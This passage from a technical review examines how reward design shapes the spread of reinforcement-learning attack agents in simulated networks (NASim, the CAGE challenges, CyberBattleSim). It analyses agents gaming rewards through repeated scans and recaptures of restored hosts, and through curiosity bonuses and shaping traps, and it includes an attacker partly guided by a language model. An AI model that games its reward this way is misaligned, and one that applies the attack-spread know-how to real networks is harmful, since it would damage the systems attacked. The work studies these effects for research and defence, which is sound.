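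The agents may not have had to search much, because the network generator produces predictable layouts. It puts one host in the public subnet, one in the sensitive subnet and up to five in each user subnet, so the seventh host is always the last machine in the first user subnet. Every version except the LSTM earned its highest average reward on networks of seven hosts. Simon and colleagues think the agents learned to go for that machine when looking for their final targets. If so, the agents found the target by its position, which would help little on a real network.

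NASimJax removes this shortcut. Simon and colleagues made each host sensitive at random, with a probability of 20% on networks of 16 hosts and 15% on networks of 26 or 40. The episode still ends when the agent has captured every sensitive host, so the agent doesn't have to decide when to stop.

The search formula gives a rough estimate of how far such an agent might spread. Suppose it can break into 20 hosts, three of which are sensitive, and it can identify those three only by entering them. It would enter 3 × 21/4, or about 16 hosts, to find all three. About 13 of those would not be targets, though some might be stepping stones. The study's success rates would not show how many extra hosts the agent entered.

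Simon and colleagues trained agents at three levels of connection between subnets and tested them at five, on 50 networks per level. With 16 hosts, the training level made no meaningful difference. Their main finding was that, with 26 or 40 hosts, agents trained on the most sparsely connected networks did best at every test level, including on networks denser than any they had trained on. They attribute this advantage to an easier start in training, since a sparse network leaves fewer hosts within reach and needs shorter attacks. Training on dense networks was hardest when the networks were largest. Agents with a learned memory succeeded about 31% of the time under a method that made small changes to earlier training networks, compared with 72% and 55% under two methods that only replayed those networks.

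Nobody has checked how training on sparse networks affects needless break-ins. An agent that learns on networks with few reachable hosts loses little by entering all of them, and it could keep doing this on a dense network, where it would do more damage. Counting the hosts taken in the existing test runs would answer the question.

NASimJax is also weaker evidence about scanning than its action costs suggest, because the simulator blocks any exploit that doesn't fit the target host's software. If the simulator checks the host's true configuration rather than the agent's scan results, the agent can learn from the list of permitted exploits what it would otherwise have learned by scanning.

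### What should a scan cost?

Designers can leave scans unpenalized, penalize them, or reward the agent for what they find. The best choice depends partly on how much a scan reveals about the target.

Suppose the target on the nine-host network always runs a certain program, and each other host has a 25% chance of running it. The attacker can scan the hosts one at a time and enter only those with the program. On average, it scans four hosts before the target and one of them has the program, so it makes two break-ins, one of them unnecessary. The table adds up the average action costs, again at 3 per break-in.

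| Strategy | Scans | Break-ins | Cost if scans are free | Cost at 1 per scan | Cost at 2 per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter hosts without scanning | 0 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Scan first, when 25% of other hosts share the clue | 5 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Scan first, when only the target has the clue | 5 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 13 |

With a 25% clue, scanning is worthwhile if the penalty per scan is below about 1.8. At a penalty of 2, the best policy is to break into hosts without scanning, and the average number of needless break-ins rises from one to four. A penalty meant to keep the attacker quiet can therefore make it enter more hosts. Action penalties also lead an agent to skip scans on a network it has memorised, but here the attacker is uncertain and would learn something from the scan.

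Setting the reward for a scan to zero avoids this problem, though discounting still penalises the time scans take. But the attacker then has little reason to be selective, and scanning everything creates a lot of network traffic. Sarraute and colleagues argue that an attacker should run a scan only if it intends to use the result. A small negative reward for each scan encourages this, because a scan that can't change the attacker's next move then only lowers its total reward.

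*Mind the Gap* gives the agent 100 points for information about the target (its operating system, services or website software) and 1,000 for compromising it. These values are based on human experts' subjective estimates. Each attack can last up to 100 steps.

An agent can easily exploit rewards this large if it can earn them repeatedly for the same fact. An agent that repeated one successful scan for 100 steps would collect 10,000 points, while one that gathered four facts and compromised the target would collect 1,400. The best policy would be to keep scanning and never finish the attack. The penalty for wrong actions in *Mind the Gap* would prevent this if it covered repeated scans.

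A more reliable fix is to reward each fact only once. Simon and colleagues do this with their discovery reward in both studies, since an agent can discover a host only once. A simulator that rewards other facts needs a record of what the agent has already learned about each host, so that a second scan with the same result earns nothing. Alternatively, the designer can keep the reward smaller than the penalty for scanning, so that repeating a scan always loses points even if the simulator rewards it every time. With a penalty of 2 points per scan, a reward of 0.5 would cut the total penalty for scanning first from 16 to 13.5, making it better than breaking in blindly.

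Rewarding each fact only once stops the agent from repeating scans, but not from collecting facts about hosts it doesn't need. At *Mind the Gap*'s rate of 100 points per fact, learning four facts about each of the eight non-target hosts on a nine-host network would earn 3,200 points, more than three times the value of the target. The paper's experiments couldn't show this effect because each used a single host.

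The agent doesn't need to break into a host to collect those facts if it can learn them from outside. In the networks of Simon and colleagues, however, a process scan requires user access, so the agent loses about 4.3 points on average to read a host's list of processes, 3.3 for the exploit and 1 for the scan. Without discounting, if the reward for the list were any larger than that, the agent would gain by breaking into an ordinary host just to read it. The information reward would then work as a per-compromise reward, even if the designer had set the value of every ordinary host to zero. To avoid this, a designer can reward only facts that an agent can learn from outside a host, or keep the reward below the combined penalty for the break-in and the scan.

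## What do the direct and the exhaustive attackers in the CAGE challenges show?

The second CAGE challenge has one attacker that knows where its target is and another that has to find it, and they spread through the network very differently. But programmers wrote both by hand, so neither shows what a reward leads an attacker to do. The challenge's scoring rules are more useful here because we can work out from them how an attacker trained on them should behave.

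### The network and the scripts

Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group opened the challenge on 1 April 2022. It simulates a factory network of 13 hosts in three subnets. The user subnet has five hosts, User0 to User4. The enterprise subnet has three servers and the defender's own machine. The operational subnet has three ordinary hosts and the operational server, which the attacker tries to disrupt. The attacker starts with root access on User0, and the defender can't remove it from that host.

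The Alan Turing Institute's *cyborg_plus_plus*, a corrected and documented version of the simulator, describes the routes to the operational server. Root access on User1 or User2 leads to Enterprise1, and root access on User3 or User4 leads to Enterprise0. Either Enterprise0 or Enterprise1 leads to Enterprise2, which leads to the operational server. An attacker therefore needs four hosts beyond its starting point, so m = 4. It could take eleven, not counting User0 and the defender's machine, so the surplus is seven.

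The direct attacker, B_line, knows the layout and takes only the four hosts it needs. It never touches the three ordinary operational hosts.

The exhaustive attacker, Meander, starts without knowing the network's layout. On each turn it takes the first available action from a fixed list: disrupt the server, scan a subnet, scan a host, escalate privileges, exploit a host. If several actions of the same type are available, it takes the one that became available first. Escalation ranks above exploits, so Meander gets root access on one host before it breaks into the next. It works through the user hosts before the enterprise servers because it discovers the servers later.

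However, Meander may not take every host. Disruption is at the top of its list, so once it has root access on the operational server, it should disrupt that server every turn and leave alone any operational hosts it hasn't yet taken.

Another script, RedSwitch, starts by behaving like Meander and switches to B_line partway through. How far it spreads depends on when it switches, which the programmer also chooses.

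### How defenders score against each attacker

Kiely and colleagues, who organised the challenge, give the defender's reward as a sum of penalties. The values for each type of host come from the Turing Institute's guide.

| Event | Defender's reward |
|---|---|
| Attacker has root access on a user or operational host, except User0 | −0.1 per step |
| Attacker has root access on an enterprise server or the operational server | −1 per step |
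| Defender restores a host to a clean state | −1 |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | −10 |

The next table gives average scores per episode. The first three rows are the organisers' baselines, as reproduced in *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022). The last row is the entry that Kiely and colleagues found most effective against Meander.

| Defender | B_line, 30 steps | Meander, 30 steps | B_line, 50 steps | Meander, 50 steps | B_line, 100 steps | Meander, 100 steps |
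|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −218.7 | −39.3 | −480.2 | −267.6 | −1,134.0 | −972.4 |
| Fixed rule that restores hosts | −58.3 | −44.3 | −93.1 | −85.8 | −184.3 | −192.6 |
| Baseline trained with PPO | −8.8 | −7.3 | −14.9 | −12.0 | −30.2 | −22.2 |
| Best entry against Meander | −3.5 | −5.6 | −6.4 | −8.7 | −13.8 | −16.6 |

Without a defender, B_line does more damage than Meander at every episode length, even though it takes over fewer hosts. Its 30-step score implies that it starts disrupting the server after about 15 steps, while Meander usually starts between steps 30 and 50. After 100 steps, Meander is still 162 points behind, and even with every host under its control it would need about another 100 steps to catch up.

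Most trained defenders reverse this order. At 100 steps, 14 of the 17 entries in Kiely and colleagues' table lost more to Meander than to B_line. Wolk and colleagues suggest that B_line's fixed path is easier to anticipate. When they tested their best entry on a network with extra links from the user hosts to the enterprise servers, its loss to B_line over 100 steps rose from 11.5 to 19.4. Its loss to Meander hardly changed, because Meander takes all the user hosts anyway.

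These scores can't be converted into numbers of hosts. A loss of 16.6 could mean that the attacker held one enterprise server for about 17 steps, or all four user hosts for about 41. The score also depends on how familiar the defender is with the attacker. Wolk and colleagues wrote a variant of Meander that can attack the same host again, which the original does only if its last exploit failed. The variant wastes turns on hosts it already holds, and it did less damage to an undefended network (794 points, compared with 972 for the original). But their best defender lost 26.8 points to the variant and 19.5 to the original, probably because it had never trained against an attacker that returns to hosts it has lost.

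*Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* charts the subnets that the B_line and Meander scripts enter against two leading defenders. B_line's intrusions are mostly in the enterprise subnet, and Meander's begin in the user subnet. These charts are the closest thing to a count of hosts, but they don't give the number per episode.

### Knowledge or aim?

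B_line and Meander differ in both starting information and goal, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. An attacker with no map, like Meander, but with the operational server as its only target, like B_line, would first take any user host, which would reveal an enterprise server. After taking that server, it would scan the subnet and find two more, of which only Enterprise2 leads onward. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the wrong one half the time. Once it had Enterprise2, it would learn the operational server's address and go straight there.

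This attacker takes 4.5 hosts on average, half a host more than B_line. Not knowing the layout therefore accounts for very little of Meander's spread on this network, and most of it comes from the rule that Meander must finish one subnet before starting the next. An attacker without a map would have to search more widely if only one of the user hosts led further into the network.

### What would the reward teach an attacker?

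Suppose a learning attacker gains whatever the defender loses, and nobody defends the network. Once it has taken the direct route and is disrupting the server, it earns

0.1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 10 = 13.1 points per step

for one user host, two enterprise servers, the operational server and the disruption. If it holds all eleven hosts, it earns

7 × 0.1 + 3 × 1 + 1 + 10 = 14.7 points per step

Kiely and colleagues' formula leaves out User0, which the attacker always holds. Including it would add 0.1 to both totals and leave the gap of 1.6 unchanged.

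The undefended scores roughly match these calculations. Between steps 50 and 100, B_line's total grows by 13.1 per step, exactly as calculated, while Meander's grows by 14.1 instead of 14.7. Some of Meander's runs may reach the server only after step 50, and if it skips the three operational hosts, it can earn at most 14.4 per step. A software bug could also contribute to the shortfall. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the corrected simulator, reports that only certain types of exploit reliably trigger the penalty for a captured host.

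The attacker's best plan is to go to the server first. Capturing and disrupting it adds 11 points per step, while another enterprise server adds 1 and a user host 0.1, so any detour delays the largest reward. Afterwards the attacker gains by spreading, because the reward doesn't penalize actions and each extra host adds points until the episode ends. It would behave like B_line for about 15 steps and then take the remaining seven hosts, which it doesn't need for the attack on the server.

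That conclusion depends on a detail the sources disagree about. In Kiely and colleagues' formula, the 10-point penalty applies only on steps when the attacker carries out the disruption. According to the Alan Turing Institute, the penalty continues until the defender restores the server, so the attacker doesn't have to repeat the action. The scripted attackers repeat it anyway, so their scores fit both accounts.

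If the attacker does have to repeat it, taking another host forfeits 30 points, because the scan, the exploit and the escalation each use a turn that would have earned 10. An extra enterprise server is then worth taking only if the attacker holds it for more than 30 steps, and a user host only if the attacker holds it for more than 300. The table gives estimated returns over 100 steps, starting from B_line's measured total and assuming that every exploit works.

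| What the attacker does after reaching the server | Hosts taken | Return if disruption continues by itself | Return if the attacker must repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays there | 4 | 1,134 | 1,134 |
| Takes the third enterprise server | 5 | about 1,220 | about 1,190 |
| Takes all seven remaining hosts | 11 | about 1,260 | about 1,050 |

The best policy therefore takes eleven hosts under one reading and five under the other, although the host values are identical. In a 30-step episode, the best policy under the second reading would take only four. Anyone with the simulator could find out which reading is correct by disrupting the server once and then doing nothing.

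The attacker gains a point, and the defender loses one, each time the defender restores a host. That is as much as the attacker would get from holding a user host for ten steps. It might therefore gain by capturing a host that is otherwise of no use to it, because the defender will then restore it.

### An attacker trained on the second challenge

Meijer (2024), in *The Art of Digital Deception*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, trained an attacker on this network. Simply reversing the defender's reward did not produce an effective attacker, so Meijer designed a separate one:

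| Event | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|
| New root access on a user host | +0.1 |
| New root access on an enterprise server | +1 |
| First scan of the operational server | +2 |
| First exploit of the operational server | +3 |
| New root access on the operational server | +5 |
| Disrupting the operational server | +25 |
| Invalid action | −0.1 |

Repeated scans and exploits of the server earned much less. The attacker received the reward for root access once per capture, not on every step. Meijer chose this so that the attacker would keep moving instead of staying on hosts it already controlled.

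The change created a different problem. The rule rewarded any increase in the total value of the hosts held but had no penalty for a decrease, so the attacker earned the reward again each time it retook a host the defender had restored. In several early versions, the two agents got stuck in this cycle on a single host. Subtracting a host's value when the attacker lost it would have removed the gain from each cycle. Meijer instead raised the reward for disruption from 10 to 25 to encourage the attacker to move on.

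The attacker first trained for 600,000 steps against a defender that only watched, and learned to consistently disrupt the server within 25 steps. It then trained for another 2 million steps against a fixed defender that had learned to stop B_line and Meander. Meijer tested all three attackers against this defender in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each.

| Attacker | Episodes with root access on the server | Episodes with the server disrupted | Defender's average score |
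|---|---|---|---|
| Meander | 0% | 0% | −27.5 |
| B_line | 0.5% | 0.3% | −23.4 |
| Trained attacker | 99.7% | 40.6% | −119.3 |

The thesis doesn't count the hosts taken per episode, but in one illustrated episode the trained attacker had taken every user host as well as the server. It generally skipped the ordinary operational hosts, which fits the rewards, since the thesis lists none for those hosts. It may have taken the extra user hosts because each capture earned 0.1, or because spare footholds were useful against a defender that kept removing it. Training the same attacker with no reward for user hosts would help separate these explanations.

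Such an experiment now takes fairly little computing time. The corrected simulator comes with MiniCAGE, a simplified version that researchers can use to train attackers and that runs up to about 1,000 times as fast. Emerson and colleagues compared it with the full simulator on six pairings of attacker and defender and found almost identical rewards. Yang and Liu also used trained attackers to compare broad and deep attacks on a modified CAGE task.

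### The fourth challenge

*CAGE Challenge 4*, from the five-country defence research partnership TTCP, has a larger network that changes from one episode to the next. Each security zone has 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user machines, and five defenders protect the network together. The attackers in the official evaluation again follow a script.

The scoring is different too. The defenders lose points when users can't work, when a user connects to a compromised service, and when an attacker disrupts a host, but not simply because an attacker holds a host. The amounts depend on the zone and the stage of a military mission. Disrupting a host in either operational zone takes 1 point from the defenders at first, but 10 while that zone's mission is active.

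An attacker that gains what the defenders lose therefore benefits more from being in the right zone at the right time than from holding many hosts. It still has some reason to spread, because each service it compromises is another that users might connect to.

*A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) trained attackers on this challenge and added rewards for progress. The attacker earned 5 points for user access to a host, 3 for root access and 5 for disrupting it, plus 8 for its first capture in a defended subnet. It also earned 0.2 for discovering a host and 0.5 for scanning one, and lost 0.1 or less for taking an action out of order. Because each compromise earns a reward and acting carries almost no penalty, the best policy should compromise many hosts.

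The attacker trained by reinforcement learning alone captured nothing. In 200 test episodes of up to 500 steps, it chose the same discovery action almost every time. Shaikh and colleagues attribute this to the small, immediate rewards for discovery and the long sequence of actions needed before a capture. They had designed the reward for a different kind of attacker and did not adjust it for this one. Rewarding the attacker for the defenders' losses may have added to the problem, because defenders can also lose points when users' work fails for unrelated reasons. The attacker would then earn points for doing very little.

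They designed the reward for an attacker that combined PPO with a language model, which set a new goal every 20 steps or after a failed action. With one small language model, the attacker captured at least one host in all 200 episodes. When the model also wrote a review of each episode for use in the next, the attacker did so in 199.

Shaikh and colleagues report how many hosts the attackers discovered (about ten per episode in both cases) but not how many they captured. Every capture requires at least one exploit, so the number of attack actions gives an upper limit. The version that wrote reviews attempted 541 exploits, escalations and disruptions in total, or 2.7 per episode, so its own attacks captured at most 2.7 hosts per episode on average. The other version attempted 17.8 per episode under the same reward, which could mean that it captured many more hosts or only that more of its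 attempts failed.

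## Do curiosity bonuses make an attacker spread further?

A curiosity bonus is extra reward for reaching situations that the agent has rarely met or can't yet predict. In a simulated attack, breaking into a new host usually creates one, so early in training the bonus encourages break-ins even on hosts worth nothing. The trained attacker should spread further only if the bonus still outweighs the penalties for taking actions when training ends.

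### Why a distant target teaches so little

An agent with an objective-only reward learns nothing about the route to a target until it reaches one by chance, which takes longer when the route crosses several subnets. Three of NASim's benchmark networks each have 16 hosts and 192 possible actions. A random attacker needs about 655 steps to capture all the targets on the network with a single subnet, and about 1,061 and 1,371 steps on the two with several.

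Discounting makes the problem worse. At γ = 0.9, which some of these studies use, a reward of 100 received 100 steps ahead adds less than 0.003 to the return. A curiosity bonus gives the agent something to learn from before it reaches that reward.

### Three measures of novelty

The agent's total reward at each step becomes

r = e + βi

where e is the ordinary reward from the simulator, i is the bonus, and β is a weight that the designer chooses. The three best-known bonuses differ in how they calculate i.

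The oldest kind counts visits. If the agent has been in state s a total of N(s) times, then

i = 1/√N(s)

In a large environment the agent rarely sees the same state twice, so raw counts help little. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaced them with pseudo-counts, which also credit a state with visits to similar states. The bonus is designed to shrink slowly as the visit count N grows. The same paper cites a proof that no bonus shrinking as fast as 1/N can guarantee near-optimal learning, because the agent would explore too little.

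The second kind rewards prediction errors. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, introduced the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which trains two models alongside the agent. An inverse model looks at two successive states and guesses which action connected them. To do this, it learns a summary φ(s) of each state that keeps what the agent's actions affect and can drop the rest, such as leaves moving in the wind. A forward model then predicts the summary of the next state, and the bonus is its squared error:

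i = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ̂(s′) is the prediction, φ(s′) is the summary of the state that actually followed, and η sets the scale.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed a simpler prediction task. They give a neural network f random settings and never change them. A second network, f̂, learns to copy its output on the observations the agent collects, and the bonus is the copying error:

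i = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The error is small for familiar observations and large for unfamiliar ones. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, PPO averaged 2,497 points without the bonus and 8,152 with it. But it is hard to predict when the bonus will run out. According to *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), how fast it falls with repeated visits depends on the details of how the networks learn.

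### A worthless host that pays at first

Suppose an attacker can reach a side host worth 0. Taking it requires a scan that costs 1 and an exploit that costs 3 and always works. The agent sees new software, new access rights and perhaps new neighbours, so it receives a bonus of 20/√N the Nth time it enters the host during training. Without discounting, the detour has these effects:

| Time the agent enters the host | Bonus | Bonus minus action costs |
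|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 | +16 |
| 4th | 10 | +6 |
| 25th | 4 | 0 |
| 100th | 2 | −2 |
| 10,000th | 0.2 | −3.8 |

For the first 24 visits, the detour to the host gains the agent points overall, just as it would if the designer had given the host a value. After the 25th, the detour loses points, so the agent has a reason to drop it.

The bonus can last much longer if the simulator counts whole states instead of hosts. Ten side hosts, each captured or not, give 1,024 combinations, and each counts as a new state. Reducing the bonus to 4 in every state would take 25 visits to each, or 25,600 in total. An agent could therefore keep earning bonuses for breaking into the same ten hosts in new combinations, long after it had found what was on each one.

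### What remains when training ends

A curiosity bonus is used only during training, so it affects the finished attacker through the learned policy, which reflects the rewards the agent received towards the end of training. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from the best one for the original task. Potential-based shaping, another kind of extra reward, leaves the best policy unchanged under certain conditions, but a curiosity bonus has no such guarantee while it lasts.

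Caron and colleagues favour a bonus for information gain, which is the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, this bonus shrinks to zero as the agent collects data. The table applies their distinction to an attacker that trains on one network with action costs and worthless side hosts.

| Bonus | Late in training | Best policy at the end |
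|---|---|---|
| Visit counts over all of training | Falls as 1/√N | Skips side hosts once the bonus is below their cost |
| Random network distillation | Falls at a rate that is hard to predict | Skips side hosts eventually |
| Information gain | Approaches zero | Skips side hosts eventually |
| Prediction error where outcomes are random | Can level off above zero | May keep taking side hosts |
| Any novelty measure that restarts every episode | As large as at the beginning | Takes every host whose bonus exceeds its cost |

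A bonus that resets every episode is equivalent to a per-compromise reward. In the example above, the agent would earn 20 for the side host in every episode, so it would never have a reason to leave that host alone. NASim's reward for discovering a host also resets every episode, but the agent earns it for finding hosts rather than entering them.

When each training episode uses a newly generated network, an information-gain bonus still fades if it measures what the agent has learned about networks in general. But if it measures what the agent has learned about the current network, the agent can earn it anew in every episode, including by finding out what is on the worthless hosts.

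A designer can phase out any of these bonuses by lowering β to zero during training. The agent then needs enough further training to unlearn its detours.

Burda and colleagues noticed that once their video-game agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that such moments stayed novel, and so kept earning a bonus, because they were hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. If the same holds in a network, the hosts that are hardest to enter would keep their bonus longest, and those may be the best-protected machines.

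Their experiments also show why scores are a poor guide to spread. An agent that planned for novelty it could find after the current game ended discovered more rooms during training than one that did not, but their average scores were about the same.

### Reward from a coin toss

Rewarding prediction error has a known weakness, the noisy-TV problem. An agent can sit in front of a screen of random static forever, because it never learns to predict the next image. Burda and colleagues saw this happen when they replaced their bonus with one for errors in predicting the next observation. Their game sometimes repeated the agent's last move at random, so the agent couldn't tell whether one more step would take it through a doorway. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points.

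Many network simulators have the same kind of randomness, because exploits succeed only some of the time. The ICM wouldn't filter it out, since the outcome of an exploit helps the inverse model identify the action. Suppose an exploit works with probability p, and a capture earns a bonus of B if the forward model gave it zero probability. A fully trained forward model predicts the average outcome, so each attempt still earns Bp(1 − p) on average. The attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed, so it earns an average total of B(1 − p) per host.

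With B = 20 and a cost of 3 per attempt, the lasting gain from a worthless host is:

| Chance that the exploit works | Average bonus per host | Average cost per host | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 80% | 4 | 3.75 | +0.25 |
| 50% | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| 20% | 16 | 15 | +1 |

The attacker can collect this bonus again in every episode because the simulator resets the hosts. It would gain by breaking into every host with an unreliable exploit, however long it had trained. Random network distillation avoids this problem because its bonus depends only on the resulting observation, and both outcomes of a familiar exploit are familiar observations.

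Such break-ins would not even count as useful exploration. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display off, or keep the display on and watch random digits and colours. The display can teach it nothing, because the agent already knows the rule the digits and colours follow.

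A reward for surprising observations favours the display at every discount factor below 1. A count bonus summed over 64 steps or more also favours the display. The information-gain reward favours inspection at every discount factor below 1, but both choices earn the same total reward when there is no discounting and time is unlimited. These results identify the policies that maximise each reward, which an agent may not learn in practice.

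Viteri and colleagues also prove that undiscounted information gain always rewards a policy that gathers strictly more evidence, provided there are finitely many possible worlds and each has some chance of being the real one. That makes it a good exploration reward, but it doesn't keep an attacker on its route. The contents of a worthless host are also evidence, so the agent is rewarded for entering the host while it is still uncertain about them.

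### Curiosity in simulated networks

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing Based on Improved Deep Q-Network*, added an ICM to an attacker in NASim and made four other changes to the learning method at the same time, including random noise in the neural network's weights and more frequent replay of surprising experiences. A second version also chose the host and the action separately, which cut the number of options on the first test network from 17 × 12 = 204 to 17 + 12 = 29.

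That network had 17 hosts. The agent received a reward of 100 for each of two sensitive hosts, −100 for a honeypot and 0 for ordinary hosts, and each action reduced its reward by between 1 and 3. A plain deep Q-network failed to learn the task. The improved agent learned it in about 1,000 episodes, and the version with separate choices in about 600. On larger networks of up to 150 hosts, the version with separate choices learned within about 200 to 400 episodes, but the improved agent without them struggled on the two largest. Both had the curiosity bonus, so the smaller set of options must explain that difference.

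The study did not include a run that removed only curiosity, and it reported rewards and steps, not the hosts taken. Its conditions would still suit a test of whether curiosity keeps an attacker spreading. Ordinary hosts had no reward value, and exploits worked between 20% and 80% of the time, so the prediction error could have stayed above zero.

*Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing* (Yang and Liu, 2022) used random network distillation as a curiosity bonus, along with a mask that discourages repeated actions, but didn't test the attacker without the bonus.

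One study, *An Intelligent Penetration Strategy for Power System Networks Using Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), has measured spread with and without a curiosity bonus. Li, Yang and colleagues combined the same five additions as Zhou and colleagues and trained the agent in a 20-node version of CyberBattleSim laid out like a power company's network. They then removed one addition at a time and tested the trained agents.

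| Version of the agent | Share of nodes held | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| All five additions | 26% | 7,150 |
| Without the ICM | 21% | 6,150 |
| Without soft Q-learning (a reward for varied actions) | 22% | 6,400 |
| Without noise in the network | 18% | 5,900 |
| Without prioritised replay | 19% | 6,050 |
| Without the dueling design (separate estimates for states and actions) | 23% | 6,300 |

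The agent with an intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) held about one more of the 20 nodes than the agent without it. The reward was 100 for each node and 1,000 for the main server, so an agent that had learned the task better would also take more nodes. Removing any of the agent's five additions reduced the spread, and removing either of two others reduced it more than removing the ICM did. The result is therefore at least as consistent with better learning as with a lasting preference for novelty.

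The figures also warrant caution. If each node gave its reward only once, capturing the whole network would earn at most 19 × 100 + 1,000 = 2,900. The reported averages are well above that, so the simulator must have given some rewards repeatedly or used other reward values. Li and colleagues also give a limit of 100 steps per episode in one place and 1,000 in another.

### A comparison that would settle it

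No known study has measured how a curiosity bonus affects needless break-ins when only the targets carry a reward. Researchers could test this in NASim by setting the value of ordinary hosts to 0 and giving every group of agents the same networks, action costs and learning method. One group would train without a bonus. Four other groups would each use a different bonus: random network distillation, an ICM, a count-based bonus that restarts every episode, or an ICM whose weight falls to zero halfway through training.

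The networks should be small enough that agents without a bonus can also learn the route. Otherwise the comparison would mostly show that agents that never get far take few hosts. The researchers would save each policy at regular intervals, run it without random actions, and count the surplus hosts. Separately counting the hosts taken during training would show how much of the extra activity was only training exploration.

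Running each experiment twice, once with exploits that always work and once with exploits that work half the time, would test the coin-toss explanation. If it is right, the ICM agents should keep a surplus only with the unreliable exploits, and lose it when the bonus weight falls to zero. The agents whose count restarts should keep their surplus with both kinds of exploit, as long as the bonus exceeds the penalty for a break-in.

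## Can extra rewards speed up learning without paying for needless break-ins?

Extra rewards can guide an attacking agent towards its target without making needless break-ins worthwhile, as long as the agent later loses the same amount. Potential-based shaping does this with a score, called a potential, that the designer gives every state. The agent gains reward when the score rises and loses reward when it falls. Most attacking agents in this field train with simpler bonuses that they don't later lose.

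### Why the extra reward cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, defined the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ as

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ(s) is the potential of state s. The agent receives F on top of its ordinary reward. Over an episode of three steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

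The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only the two ends remain. For an episode of T steps, the total is

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The agent doesn't choose its first state, so Φ(first state) is the same for every policy. In a task that never ends, the term for the final state shrinks to zero as T grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer can set the final state's potential to zero. Either way, shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

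*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that this form is necessary. Any other extra reward for moving between states, except one that only rescales the whole reward, can change the best policy in some environments.

Potentials also remove the reward for going in circles. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) reports that early experimenters found agents kept returning to any area with a bonus, because leaving it carried no penalty. A potential would have stopped Meijer's CAGE attacker from gaining reward each time it retook a restored host.

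### A bonus and a potential on the same network

In the four-host network introduced at the start, the attacker can reach the database server through either of two office computers behind a web server. Suppose that capturing a host takes one action, which always works and subtracts 1 from the reward. Capturing the database server adds 100 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.99. The attacker captures three hosts on the direct route and four if it detours through the second office computer.

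| Reward | Return, direct route | Return with detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and action costs only | 95.0 | 93.1 | Direct |
| Plus a bonus of 10 per host | 124.7 | 132.5 | Detour |
| Plus a potential of 10 per host held, set to zero at the end | 95.0 | 93.1 | Direct |
| Plus the same potential, not set to zero at the end | 124.1 | 131.5 | Detour |

The plain bonus makes the detour the better route. With the potential, an attacker on the direct route gets an extra 9.9 for its first capture and 9.8 for its second. Its last capture ends the episode, so the potential drops from 20 to zero and the attacker loses 20. After discounting, these three amounts add up to exactly zero. On the detour, the attacker gets another 9.7 for the second office computer but loses 30 at the end, and the discounted total is again zero.

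The attacker therefore gets feedback from its first break-in, as it would with a plain bonus, but has no reason to break into hosts it doesn't need. Once it holds the web server and one office computer, attacking the database server brings 79 points. Taking the other office computer first is worth 77 in total, from 8.7 points now and 69 on the next step. Going straight to the database server is worth 2 points more, the same difference as without shaping.

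### The trap at the end of an episode

The last row of the table shows what happens if the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero. The agent then keeps γᵀ × 10 for every host it holds when the episode ends, which amounts to a per-compromise reward. On this network, this reward favours the detour almost as strongly as the plain bonus does.

Grześ proved that the final state's potential can change which policy is best, because the agent's actions determine where an episode ends. In his example, one ending gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the ending with no reward has the higher return whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.1.

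*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) explains that the problem arises because each step removes the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to remove the potential it added.

Grześ shows that leaving out the shaping reward on the final step doesn't fix the problem, because the agent then keeps the potential of the second-to-last state. On the four-host network, the detour would score higher than the direct route, 122.2 to 114.6.

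The rule also applies when a simulator stops an episode at a step limit. The agent's state at that point needs a potential of zero for that episode, although the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue. A designer who sets the potential to zero only when the attacker captures its last target still rewards an attacker that captures hosts until time runs out.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes et al., 2024) uses the same idea to convert curiosity bonuses into a form that leaves the best policy unchanged under stated conditions.

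### A potential that ignores side hosts

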